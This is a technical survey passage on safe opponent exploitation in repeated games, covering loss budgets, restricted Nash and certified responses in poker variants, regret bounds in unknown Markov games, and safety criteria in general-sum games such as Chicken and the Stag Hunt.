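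The agent must also know v. If its estimate is too low by 0.01, a safe strategy appears to receive a gift of 0.01 in every round, and after 1,000 rounds the agent may risk 10 points it never gained. If the estimate is too high, there may be no strategy that satisfies the constraint when the ledger is at zero. Nobody can compute v exactly in large games, and *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* notes that even an agent's default strategy may be exploitable there. Jeary and Turrini measure gifts against the worst-case payoff of the agent's own strategy and accept the lower guarantee, which they call prime-safety. Other methods, such as the restricted Nash response, compute a response that is robust to errors in the opponent model. *Safe Equilibrium* describes the restricted Nash response as equivalent to an ε-safe best response for some ε. *Agents That Certify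 Their Own Exploits* (2026) measures the worst case of each candidate response in the original game before the agent plays it.

The agent also needs to see what its opponent did. In real poker, a player who folds doesn't show the card. The agent would then have to assume the opponent held whichever card made folding give away the least, and it would miss many of the gifts it had received.

Finally, every round must start afresh. In a Markov game, an action also affects the next state, so an agent could earn a good reward but end up in a much worse state, while its loss budget counted only the reward. McCracken and Bowling acknowledge that their guarantee does not hold in such games. In poker, the agent can avoid the problem by treating a whole hand as one round, and Wang and colleagues' method can handle games with a fixed number of stages by working backwards from the last. Driving in traffic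 has no natural point at which the game restarts.

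## Certifying a strategy before it is played, in small, large and unknown games

Safe Policy Selection and the ledger methods search the set of ε-safe strategies before every round. In rock-paper-scissors each search takes one small linear programme, but Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, judged the search infeasible even for games of moderate size. An agent can instead build a promising strategy with a less computationally demanding method, compute its worst case, and play it only if that worst case is acceptable. The computed bound is called a certificate, and it can be exact in small games. In large games the computation becomes demanding or impossible, and an agent that doesn't know the rules can't compute the bound at all.

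### Pinning the opponent to a model

Johanson and colleagues proposed a method that needs less computation, the restricted Nash response. It adds a random draw to the start of the game. With probability p the opponent must follow the agent's model of it, and otherwise it may play however it likes. The agent doesn't see the result of the draw. An equilibrium solver finds the agent's best strategy for this modified game, and the agent plays that strategy in the real one.

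A free opponent does its worst, so the solver is in effect maximising

p × (payoff against the model) + (1 − p) × (worst-case payoff).

At p = 0 this gives a safe strategy, and at p = 1 a full best response. In the earlier example, where the opponent was predicted to play rock half the time, each unit of exploitability added half a unit of gain until exploitability reached 1/3, and an eighth of a unit after that. Raising exploitability to 1/3 is worthwhile if p/2 > 1 − p, which means p > 2/3. Raising it further is worthwhile if p/8 > 1 − p, which means p > 8/9.

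| p | Strategy (rock, paper, scissors) | Gain if the model is right | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| between 2/3 and 8/9 | 1/3, 2/3, 0 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| above 8/9 | 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

So p gives only coarse control over the strategy here. The 0.1-safe strategy from the earlier example is a solution only at p = 2/3, where it ties with several others. Poker has many more intermediate strategies, so p gives finer control there.

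Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability earns more against the model than a restricted Nash response does. Suppose the response σ has exploitability ε. In the modified game it earns p × u(σ, model) + (1 − p)(v − ε). Any other strategy with exploitability of at most ε does at least as well on the second term. If it also did better against the model, it would do better overall, and σ would not have been a solution. The proof doesn't give the value of ε in advance, however. The designer picks p, solves the game, and only then learns how exploitable the response is.

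They tested the idea in two-player limit Texas hold'em, against eight existing poker programs. For each of seven programs they built a model from observed hands, then computed both an ordinary best response and a restricted Nash response with an exploitability of about 100. The unit is a thousandth of a small bet per hand. (A player who folds every hand loses 750.)

| Program modelled | Best response: against that program | Best response: average over all eight | Restricted response: against that program | Restricted response: average over all eight |
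|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −129 | 85 | 43 |
| S1399 | 118 | −11 | 112 | 58 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −148 | 293 | 46 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −142 | 582 | 78 |

The best responses did badly against every opponent but their target. A60 is a terrible player, yet it beat every best response except the one built to beat it. The restricted responses gave up much of the gain against the two weakest programs but won on average against the whole field. However, a near-equilibrium program averaged 56, better than two of the four restricted responses in the table. A restricted response is worth having if the model is roughly right, and it loses little if the model is wrong.

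### Trusting the model only where there is data

A single p applies the same confidence to every part of the model, which is rarely justified because an agent sees its opponent's opening moves in every hand and some later situations almost never. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling (2009) found that with fewer than 100,000 observed hands, raising p produced strategies that were more exploitable and also earned less against the real opponent. A million hands of the opponent playing against itself were useless, because they never reached many of the situations that the agent would later create. In those situations, the model used its default assumption that the opponent always calls.

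Their data-biased response sets a separate probability for each situation. One version uses

p = p_max × n / (n + 1),

where n is the number of times the agent has seen the opponent act in that situation. With p_max = 1, one observation gives p = 1/2, nine give 0.9, and none gives 0. An opponent whom the agent has never seen in some situation is therefore free there, and the agent prepares for the worst. In the tests, a version that reached full confidence after ten observations gained almost nothing from 100 or 1,000 hands, but did no worse than equilibrium play either. It also learned something useful from the self-play data.

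Neither method checks the result, though. A careful model makes a dangerous strategy less likely, but the agent still plays whatever the solver returns.

### Certifying the finished strategy

Boning Li and Longbo Huang added the missing check in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, published in July 2026. Their method, CS-RNR, has a fixed loss budget per hand. They tested it mainly in Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards, two betting rounds and 288 distinct situations in which a player may have to act. A match lasted 800 hands and the budget was 0.15 chips per hand. The agent begins with a near-equilibrium strategy and proceeds as follows:

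1. **Count.** After each hand, the agent adds the opponent's actions to running totals. It pools similar situations, such as all those in which the opponent holds a pair and faces a raise, which leaves 30 frequencies to track.
2. **Flag deviations.** At six checkpoints, the agent puts a confidence interval around each frequency. It flags a frequency only if the whole interval lies more than 0.10 away from the equilibrium figure.
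3. **Build a cautious model.** For each flagged frequency, the model assumes the smallest deviation that the interval allows. Everywhere else it assumes equilibrium play.
4. **Solve a restricted game.** The agent computes a data-biased response to this model at one of seven levels of p, from 0 to 0.9.
5. **Certify.** The agent computes a full best response to the finished candidate in the original game. The certificate B is the amount by which that best response beats the opponent's equilibrium payoff. If B is within the budget, the agent may adopt the candidate and try a higher p, up to two levels per checkpoint. If not, it discards the candidate.

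Suppose the equilibrium strategy raises 30% of the time in some pool, and the interval for the opponent's rate is 45% to 61%. The whole interval is above 40%, so the agent flags it. The model then uses an excess of 15 percentage points, although the observed excess is about 23.

The intervals come from a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that, with a stated probability, all contain the true value. An agent that recomputed an ordinary 95% interval after every hand would eventually see a deviation that isn't there. With the confidence sequence, the chance of any false flag during a match against an opponent with a fixed strategy is at most 5%.

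The proof of safety needs none of these statistics. B is by definition the most that any opponent can win beyond its equilibrium payoff, and the best-response calculation doesn't use the model. In a zero-sum game the agent therefore expects at least v − B in every hand, even from an opponent who knows its strategy and its algorithm. **A wrong model can cost the agent its gain, but cannot push its expected loss over the budget.** (There is a small correction, because the solver knows v only approximately and any error in v adds to the bound.)

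The budget applies to each hand and doesn't shrink after losses. An opponent who took the full 0.15 every time would win 120 chips over 800 hands, whereas Safe Policy Selection limits the total loss. A designer could combine the two, using a ledger to set the budget and a certificate to enforce it.

### What the certificate buys

Li and Huang compared five other approaches with CS-RNR against 24 scripted opponents. Half made one or two glaring mistakes, and half deviated slightly from equilibrium everywhere. Leaving out the equilibrium strategy, whose gain is 0 by definition, the average gains per hand above v near the end of the match were:

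| Method | Gain | Highest exploitability of any strategy played |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Yes/no gate | 0.034 | no certificate |
| Plain mixture, p = 0.5 | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response, fixed p = 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| CS-RNR | 0.209 | 0.150 |

The gate tries out an exploit in a tenth of hands and switches to it fully once the winnings prove that it works. CS-RNR gained 6.2 times as much as the gate. The plain mixture, which chooses each hand with equal probability between equilibrium play and a best response to the same cautious model, gained slightly more than CS-RNR, but its exploitability reached 13.6 times the budget. The cautious model is close to equilibrium, and against such an opponent many actions are worth almost the same. A best response chooses between them based on tiny differences and ignores how badly each could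 turn out, and the mixture has this weakness in the half of hands where it plays the best response.

The comparison with the gate overstates the certificate's benefit, however. A restricted response at a fixed p of 0.5 earned nearly as much as CS-RNR and kept exploitability under 0.15 without any check, so most of the improvement comes from the older technique. But 0.5 just happened to be a safe choice. In a further test, a fixed p of 0.7 produced an exploitability of 0.248, and the method had no check to stop the agent from playing that strategy.

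Li and Huang tested the guarantee against three adaptive opponents in Leduc, a larger Leduc game and Liar's Dice. The agent's loss stayed within the certified limit in all 36,000 hands, allowing for a small numerical tolerance. One opponent played a perfect counter-strategy in every hand, and its largest expected win in Leduc was 0.0633, the same as the certified limit to four decimal places. Without a budget, the same agent lost 1.79 per hand. Another opponent played badly to lure the agent into an exploit and then punished it. The agent lost 0.009 per hand to this opponent with the budget and 1.25 without it. The inequality holds by construction, so the audit tests the code, and the results suggest that the code is correct.

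The agent struggles to find anything to exploit. It needs about 1,000 observations to establish that an opponent takes some action 28% of the time rather than 10%, but an 800-hand match supplies only 40 to 155 per pool. A version of CS-RNR tuned for long matches found something to exploit in one of the 12 opponents with slight deviations after 800 hands, in five after 2,400 and in seven after 5,000. In the larger Leduc game, three opponents made blunders worth at least 1.3 chips per hand to a perfect exploiter, but CS-RNR gained nothing from them in 800 hands because the situations in which they blundered hardly ever arose.

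### How much a safe agent can observe

The agent could steer play towards the situations it needs to see, but doing so may itself be exploitable, so the losses it risks must count towards the loss budget. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (Guo, August 2026) works out how much observation a given budget allows.

The question is pressing in poker because folded cards stay hidden. Suppose an opponent holds a high or a low card equally often and calls half of all bets. It might call with every high card and fold every low one, or do the reverse. Its public actions would look the same either way, but the right replies would be very different. An agent that counts only the hands in which it saw the opponent's card will conclude that the opponent never folds, however long it plays.

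A probe solves this by playing every called hand until both players show their cards. If the agent then sees a high card in 40% of hands and a low card in 10%, it can work out what the opponent folded. The opponent was dealt each type of card in 50% of hands, so it folded a high card in 10% of hands and a low card in 40%.

Guo defines the safe observation capacity of a situation as the greatest weight with which the agent can steer play there while keeping its own worst case within the budget. A linear programme computes it. Capacity rises with the budget, but with diminishing returns. Suppose one plan reaches the situation with weight 0.1 and loses nothing in the worst case, while another reaches it with weight 0.5 and loses 0.2. Choosing between them by a fair coin toss reaches it with weight 0.3 and loses at most 0.1, so the capacity at a budget of 0.1 is at least 0.3, halfway between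 the two plans' weights. Some situations have zero capacity at zero budget, so a perfectly safe agent can never learn what its opponent does there.

Under some technical conditions, the number of hands needed is inversely proportional to the capacity and to the square of the error the agent will tolerate. This number can be large. In one test against an opponent who folds too often in the last betting round, probing raised the certified gain from 0.485 to 0.692 with a million hands of data. The estimates assume that the opponent's strategy stays fixed, but the guarantee holds even if it changes, because every probe is itself a strategy within the budget.

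### Games too large to solve

Leduc is small enough that certification adds little time. The best-response pass takes 3 milliseconds, compared with 6.6 seconds to solve the restricted game. Two-player limit Texas hold'em has about 9 × 10^17 states, and the no-limit game has 10^161 decision points. *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) explains that computing a worst case conventionally requires visiting the entire game tree. Designers therefore shrink the game, for instance by treating similar hands as identical. A certificate for the shrunken game doesn't apply to the real game, because a real opponent can use the distinctions that the designer removed. The equilibrium of the shrunken game isn't an equilibrium of the real one either, so the agent has no safe strategy to fall back on and doesn't know v.

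One response, Jeary and Turrini's prime-safety, replaces v with v′, the worst-case payoff of the agent's starting strategy. The agent must still compute v′, but evaluating one strategy is much easier than solving the game.

With this change, an agent with a worse basic strategy can earn more against a weak opponent. In a six-card version of Kuhn poker, an agent that had computed its basic strategy on a three-card game had a v′ of −0.0978, compared with −0.0611 for an agent that had solved the full game. Using the adapted RWYWE algorithm against an opponent who played at random, the three-card agent earned 0.4813 per hand and the full-game agent only 0.2701. Because its v′ is lower, the three-card agent counts more of its ordinary results as gifts and takes more risks with them. Even an equilibrium opponent appears to give it as much as 0.027 per hand. Against the dynamic opponent, who stops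 making mistakes after 100 hands, the three-card agent did worse, earning −0.0472 per hand compared with −0.0352 for the full-game agent.

The guarantee is only as strong as the starting strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if the starting strategy is always to play rock, then v′ = −1 and every strategy is prime-safe.

In *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games*, Ge, Xu and colleagues use a similar idea, adaptation safety, which requires that an agent be no more exploitable when it adapts to its opponent than it would have been otherwise. They consider the traditional standard too strict when even the default strategy is exploitable. An agent can meet their standard and still be exploitable.

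### Bounding the risk during search

Strong poker programs don't rely on one precomputed strategy. They compute a rough strategy for the whole game (a blueprint) and refine it during play, solving only the part of the game that remains. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, build exploitation into this step. Their Safe Exploitation Search estimates which cards the opponent is likely to hold on reaching the current position. It then looks for a continuation that maximises

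α × (average improvement on the blueprint, given the estimate) + (1 − α) × (improvement in the worst case).

The structure resembles a restricted Nash response, with α in place of p, but the method relies on the model only for what the opponent holds, not for what it will do next. Liu and colleagues compared the method in poker with a restricted response adapted for search, giving both the same slightly inaccurate model. However, α and p aren't strictly equivalent.

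| α or p | Restricted response with search: exploitability | Restricted response with search: winnings | Safe Exploitation Search: exploitability | Safe Exploitation Search: winnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 5.2 | 29 | 5.2 |
| 0.3 | 35 | 1.6 | 28 | 6.2 |
| 0.7 | 134 | −27.2 | 42 | 6.0 |
| 1 | 981 | −88.9 | 55 | 3.3 |

They also proved a bound. Let Δ be the largest error in the blueprint's values at the positions where search begins, and let τ measure how far the estimated card probabilities depart from those at equilibrium, in relative terms. Compared with the best strategy that differs from the blueprint only in the searched positions, the refined strategy's exploitability is higher by at most

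2Δ / (1 − (2τ + 1)α).

Ordinary safe search, with α = 0, has a bound of 2Δ. With α = 0.3, the bound is 2.9Δ if the opponent's cards are distributed as at equilibrium, and 20Δ if some holding is twice as likely as it should be. When τ exceeds 7/6, there is no bound. Unlike the CS-RNR certificate, this guarantee therefore depends on the opponent model, and it is weakest against opponents far from equilibrium, who are the ones worth exploiting. A designer also cannot calculate the bound in a large game, because computing Δ requires the equilibrium, which is unknown. The table's exploitability figures are measurements, and they are much more encouraging than the bound.

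### Games whose rules the agent must learn

Poker programs know the rules of poker, but a reinforcement learning agent often starts without knowing what reward or next state will follow from any combination of actions. Such an agent can't guarantee v from the first round, so researchers study how quickly it can approach v. They divide play into K episodes of H steps each and measure regret, which here is K × v minus the agent's total expected payoff. If regret grows more slowly than K, the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero, whatever the opponent does.

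The problem is tractable when the agent can see its opponent's actions. It can then estimate the consequences of each pair of actions and solve one matrix game per state, as minimax-Q does. To explore, it treats combinations it has rarely tried as if they yielded high rewards. R-max (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) uses this principle to come close to v in polynomial time. *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games* (Tian, Wang and colleagues, 2020) proves a regret bound for another such algorithm that grows in proportion to √(H⁵ABSK), where A and B are the numbers of actions available to the agent and its opponent, and S is the number of states.

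Even in a small game, this bound is informative only after many episodes. With 10 steps, 10 states and three actions each, the bound is 3,000√K, ignoring constants and logarithms. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, the agent can't lose more than 10 per episode anyway, so the bound adds no protection against an adversarial opponent until about 90,000 episodes have been played.

An agent that can't see its opponent's actions has a harder task, because it can never learn the rules completely. If it plays the same action twice in the same state and gets different results, it can't tell whether the opponent or chance was responsible. *As Safe As It Gets* (Kuminov and Tennenholtz, 2008) gave the first polynomial-time algorithm for this case, but with two restrictions. First, the game must have an action that returns play to the start, because without one an exploring agent could get permanently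 stuck in a bad state. Second, for each of the agent's actions, every opponent action must lead to a different payoff. Rock-paper-scissors and the Prisoner's Dilemma meet the second restriction, but the Stag Hunt with the extra punishing move doesn't, because an agent that hunts stag and gets 0 can't tell whether its co-player hunted hare or scared the animals away.

Tian and colleagues removed both restrictions. Their algorithm does not learn the rules. For each state, it keeps an estimate of the state's value and a weight for each of the agent's actions. It shifts weight towards actions that have led to good results, but always keeps some randomness. Over K episodes, regret grows in proportion to K^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. Cutting the average regret per episode to a tenth therefore takes 1,000 times as many episodes, compared with 100 times as many under the bound for an agent that sees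 the opponent's actions.

Because the algorithm never observes the opponents' actions, its bound doesn't depend on the number of opponents, which is an advantage when there are many. Four opponents with 10 actions each have 10,000 joint actions, and a method that tracks every combination has to learn about all of them.

### Targets that are out of reach

A more ambitious target than securing v is to do as well as the best fixed policy in hindsight. If an opponent plays rock for the first half of a match and paper for the second, the best fixed policy is to always play paper, which wins every round in the first half and ties every round in the second. In matrix games, algorithms such as Hedge match the average payoff of the best fixed policy in the long run. The next question is whether an agent can do the same in a Markov game.

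In general, an agent that doesn't see its opponent's actions can't learn to match the best fixed policy in hindsight without a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the length of the game. Tian and colleagues proved this with a game that works like a combination lock. The agent makes a binary choice at each of H steps and gets a reward only if all of them are right. The opponent controls which states the agent passes through and scrambles them at random in every episode, so the agent learns only whether the whole combination was correct. The best fixed policy opens the lock every time, but an agent that has to search for the combination faces about a million possibilities with 20 steps and a trillion with 40.

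Liu, Wang and Jin (2022) proved in *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* that even when the learner sees the opponent's actions, regret can grow exponentially with the episode length H. This can happen in a game with only a handful of states and actions, against an opponent whose policy never changes, because that policy may depend on everything that has happened so far in the episode. Such an opponent can simulate a system with hidden state, and some of these systems take exponentially many trials to learn. An opponent that picks at random each episode from a small set of much simpler policies is nearly as hard to play well against.

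Liu, Wang and Jin then assume that the opponent reveals its entire policy after each episode. Regret against the best policy that looks only at the current state then grows in proportion to √K, but finding the right moves may still take an impractical amount of computation, even for an agent that knows the rules. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) shows that, unless a standard conjecture in computer science is false, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn a best response to every fixed opponent that remembers the past. If the opponent's policy depends only on the current state, the task reduces to ordinary single-agent reinforcement learning, for which efficient algorithms exist.

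An agent in an unknown game can therefore learn to secure v against any opponent, but it can't be guaranteed to also exploit a weak one. These hardness results don't depend on the opponent's payoffs, so they also apply to general-sum games.

Measuring regret in hindsight can also mislead in games where both sides can gain. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma where the co-player copies the agent's previous action, an agent that always defects earns 1/4 per round and misses the 3/4 from mutual cooperation. But cooperating against the defections its co-player played would have earned 0, so the agent has no regret by this measure. Policy regret includes the loss of 1/2 per round, because it compares the agent's payoff with what it would have received if the co-player had reacted to a different policy. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) shows that low policy regret is also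 unattainable in general. If the co-player has limited memory and responds consistently to similar policies, the agent can achieve policy regret proportional to the square root of the number of episodes. Some steps of the paper's algorithms are still too slow to compute, and it leaves open whether efficient algorithms exist.

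## Choosing a guarantee in two-player games where both can gain

A safety guarantee concerns only the agent's own payoff, so it holds whether the co-player gains or loses. A designer can therefore find a safe strategy for a general-sum game by replacing the co-player's payoff with the negative of the agent's, which makes the game zero-sum. A maximin strategy for this zero-sum game guarantees the agent the same minimum payoff in the original game. Loss budgets and certificates also apply to general-sum games because they depend only on the agent's worst case.

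In a two-player zero-sum game, though, a pair of safe strategies is always an equilibrium, and this is no longer true when both players can gain. In the game of Chicken, two drivers approach a single-lane bridge from opposite ends, and each can swerve or go straight. These payoffs come from DiGiovanni and Tewari (2021), in *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games*:

| | Co-player swerves | Co-player goes straight |
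|---|---|---|
| Agent swerves | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/4, 1 |
| Agent goes straight | 1, 1/4 | 0, 0 |

Swerving guarantees the agent 1/4, and no strategy guarantees more, so v = 1/4. But if both drivers play safe by swerving, either could have doubled its payoff by going straight instead. In one equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 1/3 and has an expected payoff of 1/3. An agent that follows this equilibrium is guaranteed only 1/12, which is 1/6 below v. The designer therefore has to choose between playing safe and playing an equilibrium strategy, a choice that never arises in rock-paper-scissors.

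### Safety as one criterion among several

Designers of learning algorithms for repeated games usually want more than safety. DiGiovanni and Zell (2021), in *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning*, describe three criteria proposed by Powers and Shoham, each of which must hold with high probability once the match is long enough:

- **Targeted optimality:** against any co-player from a chosen class, the agent earns nearly as much as a best response would.
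- **Efficiency in self-play:** against a copy of itself, the agent earns nearly as much as in an equilibrium that no other equilibrium-or-not outcome could improve for both players.
- **Safety:** against anyone at all, the agent's average payoff is nearly v or higher.

Targeted optimality needs a chosen class of co-players because no algorithm can respond well to all co-players. Suppose a co-player in the Prisoner's Dilemma is either an unconditional cooperator or a "grim trigger" player, who cooperates until the agent defects once and then defects forever. The agent can't tell them apart without defecting. If it never defects, it earns 3/4 per round from the unconditional cooperator when it could earn 1 by defecting. But an agent that defects to find out which player it faces may earn only 1/4 per round for the rest of the match. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive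 Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) proves a related result, that no learning algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with every partner that adapts.

### CMLeS: learning a co-player's habits

Chakraborty and Stone (2010), in *Convergence, Targeted Optimality, and Safety in Multiagent Learning*, chose co-players with a limited memory as their target class. Such a co-player bases its next move on the last K rounds and nothing earlier. Tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's previous move, has K = 1. The agent doesn't know K, only an upper limit, K_max. Their algorithm, CMLeS (Convergence with Model Learning and Safety), works as follows:

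1. The agent computes an equilibrium of the one-round game and plays its part. It assumes that any copy of itself will compute the same equilibrium.
2. If the co-player's action frequencies don't fit that equilibrium, the agent plays a set sequence of moves that a copy would also play. It varies the last move of the sequence, so that a co-player with a short memory will eventually fail to match it.
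3. Once the agent knows that it isn't facing a copy, it builds one model of the co-player for each possible memory length. It adopts the shortest length beyond which longer models predict no better.
4. It treats the last few rounds as the state of an ordinary reinforcement learning problem and uses R-max to learn a near-best response. If no memory length fits, it plays its maximin strategy.

Against tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent learns that defecting brings defection in return, so it cooperates and earns 3/4 per round.

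Chakraborty and Stone tested CMLeS in a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma against two co-players who defected if the agent had defected in any of the last five rounds. With K_max = 10, an earlier algorithm, PCM(A), had to explore all 8^10 (about a billion) possible histories. CMLeS needed to explore only histories of the true length, at most 32,768. It identified the memory length in about 2,000 steps and was playing almost optimally by 16,000. When the co-players acted at random half the time, it took about 30,000 steps.

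CMLeS's safety guarantee is weaker than that of Safe Policy Selection (SPS) in two ways. First, Chakraborty and Stone exclude from all their guarantees a co-player that knows exactly how CMLeS makes decisions and plans to fool it. A determined adversary may be such a co-player, and SPS does protect against it. Second, CMLeS guarantees only that the agent will eventually play its maximin strategy against a co-player it can't model, while SPS limits the total expected loss in a match of any length. Targeted optimality also doesn't extend to co-players like grim trigger, whose punishment the agent can never recover from.

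Two copies of CMLeS each earn only 1/4 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the one-round game. Either copy would have learned to cooperate with a tit-for-tat player. Chakraborty and Stone consider it straightforward to use an equilibrium of the repeated game instead, which could include cooperation. DiGiovanni and Zell doubt that the proof would still hold, because a repeated game has infinitely many equilibria. They also describe Manipulator, an algorithm that starts by proposing the arrangement that is best for itself while giving the other player at least that player's safety value. If the other player doesn't go along with it, Manipulator learns a best response, and it plays safe when its payoff drops too low.

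### Allowing for a self-interested co-player

CMLeS falls back on maximin play when its models fail, as if every unpredictable co-player were hostile. Damer and Gini allow for the possibility that a co-player who departs from the agent's prediction is just pursuing its own interests. Their method, the restricted Stackelberg response with safety (RSRS), takes its name from the Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it and best-responds. The agent acts as if it were the leader and chooses the strategy σ that maximises

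w × u(σ, prediction) + (1 − w) × u(σ, co-player's best response to σ)

subject to u(σ, b) ≥ v − r for every co-player action b.

The weight w is the agent's confidence in its prediction, and r is its loss budget. To find σ, the agent solves a linear programme for each co-player action, finding the best strategy to which that action is a best response, and then picks the best of these solutions. The restricted Nash response also weighs a prediction against an opponent free to choose its own strategy, but it requires the agent's strategy to be a best response too, which rules out some profitable commitments.

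In the Stag Hunt, suppose the agent predicts that its co-player will hunt hare. A self-interested co-player is willing to hunt stag if the agent does so at least half the time. (At exactly half it is indifferent, and the method assumes the choice that suits the agent.) Hunting stag half the time has an exploitability of 1/8. With a smaller loss budget than that, the agent can't attract a self-interested partner and always hunts hare. With r = 1/8, it has two candidates:

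| Agent's strategy | Co-player hunts hare, as predicted | Co-player best-responds | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always hare | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Stag half the time | 1/8 | 7/8 | 1/8 |

The agent hunts stag half the time unless w is above 5/6. At that threshold, switching to hare gains 1/8 if the prediction is right and loses 5/8 if the co-player best-responds, a ratio of 1 to 5. Damer and Gini proved that whenever a change in w makes the agent switch strategies, the ratio of gain to loss is (1 − w)/w.

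In a repeated game, the agent sets r by the SPS rule. It estimates w by comparing how well the prediction and self-interest each explain the co-player's past moves. The model of self-interest allows for imperfect choices, since otherwise a co-player could hide its motives by always picking its second-best action.

The potential gain is clearest in the Traveller's Dilemma, one of the games in which Damer and Gini tested RSRS. Two players each name a number from 1 to 10, and both receive the lower number. If the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gains an extra 1 and the other loses 1. Both naming 1 is the only pair of choices from which either player would lose by switching alone. Naming 1 is also the safe strategy, with v = 1. An agent that commits to naming 10 risks getting 0, just 1 below v, but a co-player that best-responds will name 9 or 10, which gives the agent at least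 8. In tests lasting 100 rounds, RSRS did well against an opponent that best-responded to its actual mixed strategy, while SPS gradually shifted to naming 1. Against an opponent that tried only to lower the agent's payoff, RSRS eventually named 1, but a version without the safety constraint did not.

The method adjusts slowly when a co-player changes its behaviour. One test opponent watched for 50 rounds before it started to respond. By then, the agent had a large loss budget and estimated with high confidence that its opponent was not best-responding. Damer and Gini have no performance guarantee for how the agent learns w, but the constraint on r still limits the agent's losses if w is wrong.

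### Safe equilibrium

Sam Ganzfried's *Safe Equilibrium* replaces the prediction with a single number, the probability q that the co-player is irrational. (Ganzfried writes ε, which here already stands for a loss.) With probability q the co-player does whatever hurts the agent most, and otherwise it best-responds to the agent. The agent best-responds to this mixture. A competent co-player can count as irrational if it values the outcomes differently from what the agent assumes or follows a different equilibrium.

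Suppose the agent always hunts stag in the Stag Hunt. A rational co-player joins in and an irrational one hunts hare, so the agent expects 1 − q. Switching to hare against the same mixture would earn

(3/4)(1 − q) + (1/4)q = 3/4 − q/2.

Hunting stag is at least as good as hunting hare when 1 − q ≥ 3/4 − q/2, which means q ≤ 1/2. **An agent can therefore hunt stag in a "safe equilibrium" even if it thinks its co-player is as likely to be hostile as rational.** But its worst case is still 0, which is 1/4 below v, so the strategy doesn't meet the maximin guarantee. Always hunting hare is also part of a safe equilibrium for every q, so when q ≤ 1/2 the concept doesn't determine which of the two the agent should choose.

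A safe equilibrium can also include a strategy that is neither maximin nor Nash. In Ganzfried's security game, a defender protects one of three targets. The defender's Nash strategy is part of a safe equilibrium for q up to 0.314, and its maximin strategy is part of one for q above 0.569. Between those values, the defender uses a different strategy, protecting the targets with probabilities 0.44, 0.37 and 0.19.

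Every finite game has a safe equilibrium, but finding one is as hard in general as finding a Nash equilibrium. On a laptop, an exact method took under a second on average for two players with 20 actions each, and almost eight minutes for three players with five actions each. Maximin strategies don't have this computational problem, and they don't require an estimate of q.

### Denying the co-player an unfair share

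A safe agent can still reward a co-player for treating it badly. In Chicken, the agent's best response to a "bully" who always goes straight is to swerve, which earns the agent the guaranteed 1/4 and gives the bully 1. Anyone who knows the agent will respond this way has a reason to send a bully against it.

DiGiovanni and Tewari therefore add a separate requirement, non-exploitability. They define a fair outcome as one that maximises the smaller of the two players' gains over their safety values. In Chicken, the players can achieve it by tossing a public coin to decide who goes first, which gives each 5/8 on average. An algorithm is non-exploitable if a co-player can't average more than its own fair share with a policy that prevents the agent from earning close to the agent's fair share. The formal definition covers only co-players that have limited memory and would profit from such a policy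 against a maximin agent.

Neither property implies the other, as two strategies for Chicken show:

| Agent's strategy | Agent's payoff against the bully | Bully's payoff | Safe? | Non-exploitable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | 1/4 | 1 | yes | no |
| Follow the coin, whatever the co-player does | 1/8 | 1/2 | no | yes |

An agent that follows the coin goes straight half the time and crashes into the bully. It earns 1/8 less than v, but the bully earns only 1/2, less than the 5/8 it could have had by taking turns. Always defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma satisfies both requirements, because the action that punishes a defector is also the safe one. In Chicken, punishing a bully means giving up the guarantee, at least for a while. This is worthwhile only if it changes how co-players behave or which algorithms their designers choose. Punishment doesn't deter an adversarial co-player,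 which will accept a lower payoff to hurt the agent.

DiGiovanni and Tewari's algorithm, Lead and Follow Fairly (LAFF), tries several approaches in descending order of potential payoff. It starts by learning a best response, then tries bullying the co-player, proposing the fair outcome and finally playing maximin. Between these attempts, it returns to best-response learning. It moves on when its average payoff falls too far below the current approach's target. If the agent detects that its co-player is exploiting it during best-response or maximin play, it switches to enforcing the fair outcome.

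With high probability, LAFF's average shortfall shrinks towards zero against three classes of co-player, each with its own benchmark. Against arbitrary co-players the benchmark is v, but the result excludes those that earn more than their fair share against a maximin agent. DiGiovanni and Tewari deliberately exclude these players because the agent can't both punish them and guarantee itself v.

LAFF played in a tournament of eight algorithms over 11 games, each lasting 200,000 rounds. When each algorithm faced the rival that did best against it, LAFF earned the second-highest payoff, behind Bully. If two designers both chose LAFF, neither could gain by switching to another algorithm in the pool. The same was true if one chose Bully and the other chose Q-learning, which yields to bullying strategies. But two copies of Bully averaged less than 0.5 each, compared with about 0.75 for two copies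 of LAFF. In three of the games, LAFF kept falling short of the benchmark it should have reached against some co-players, possibly because its switching thresholds were hard to tune.

### What no-regret learning secures

A no-regret learner, such as Hedge, eventually matches the average payoff of the best single action in hindsight. In a matrix game, this makes the learner safe in the long run. The co-player's action frequencies over the match form a mixed strategy, and against any mixed strategy at least one action earns v or more. The learner's average payoff therefore approaches v or better, in both general-sum and zero-sum games.

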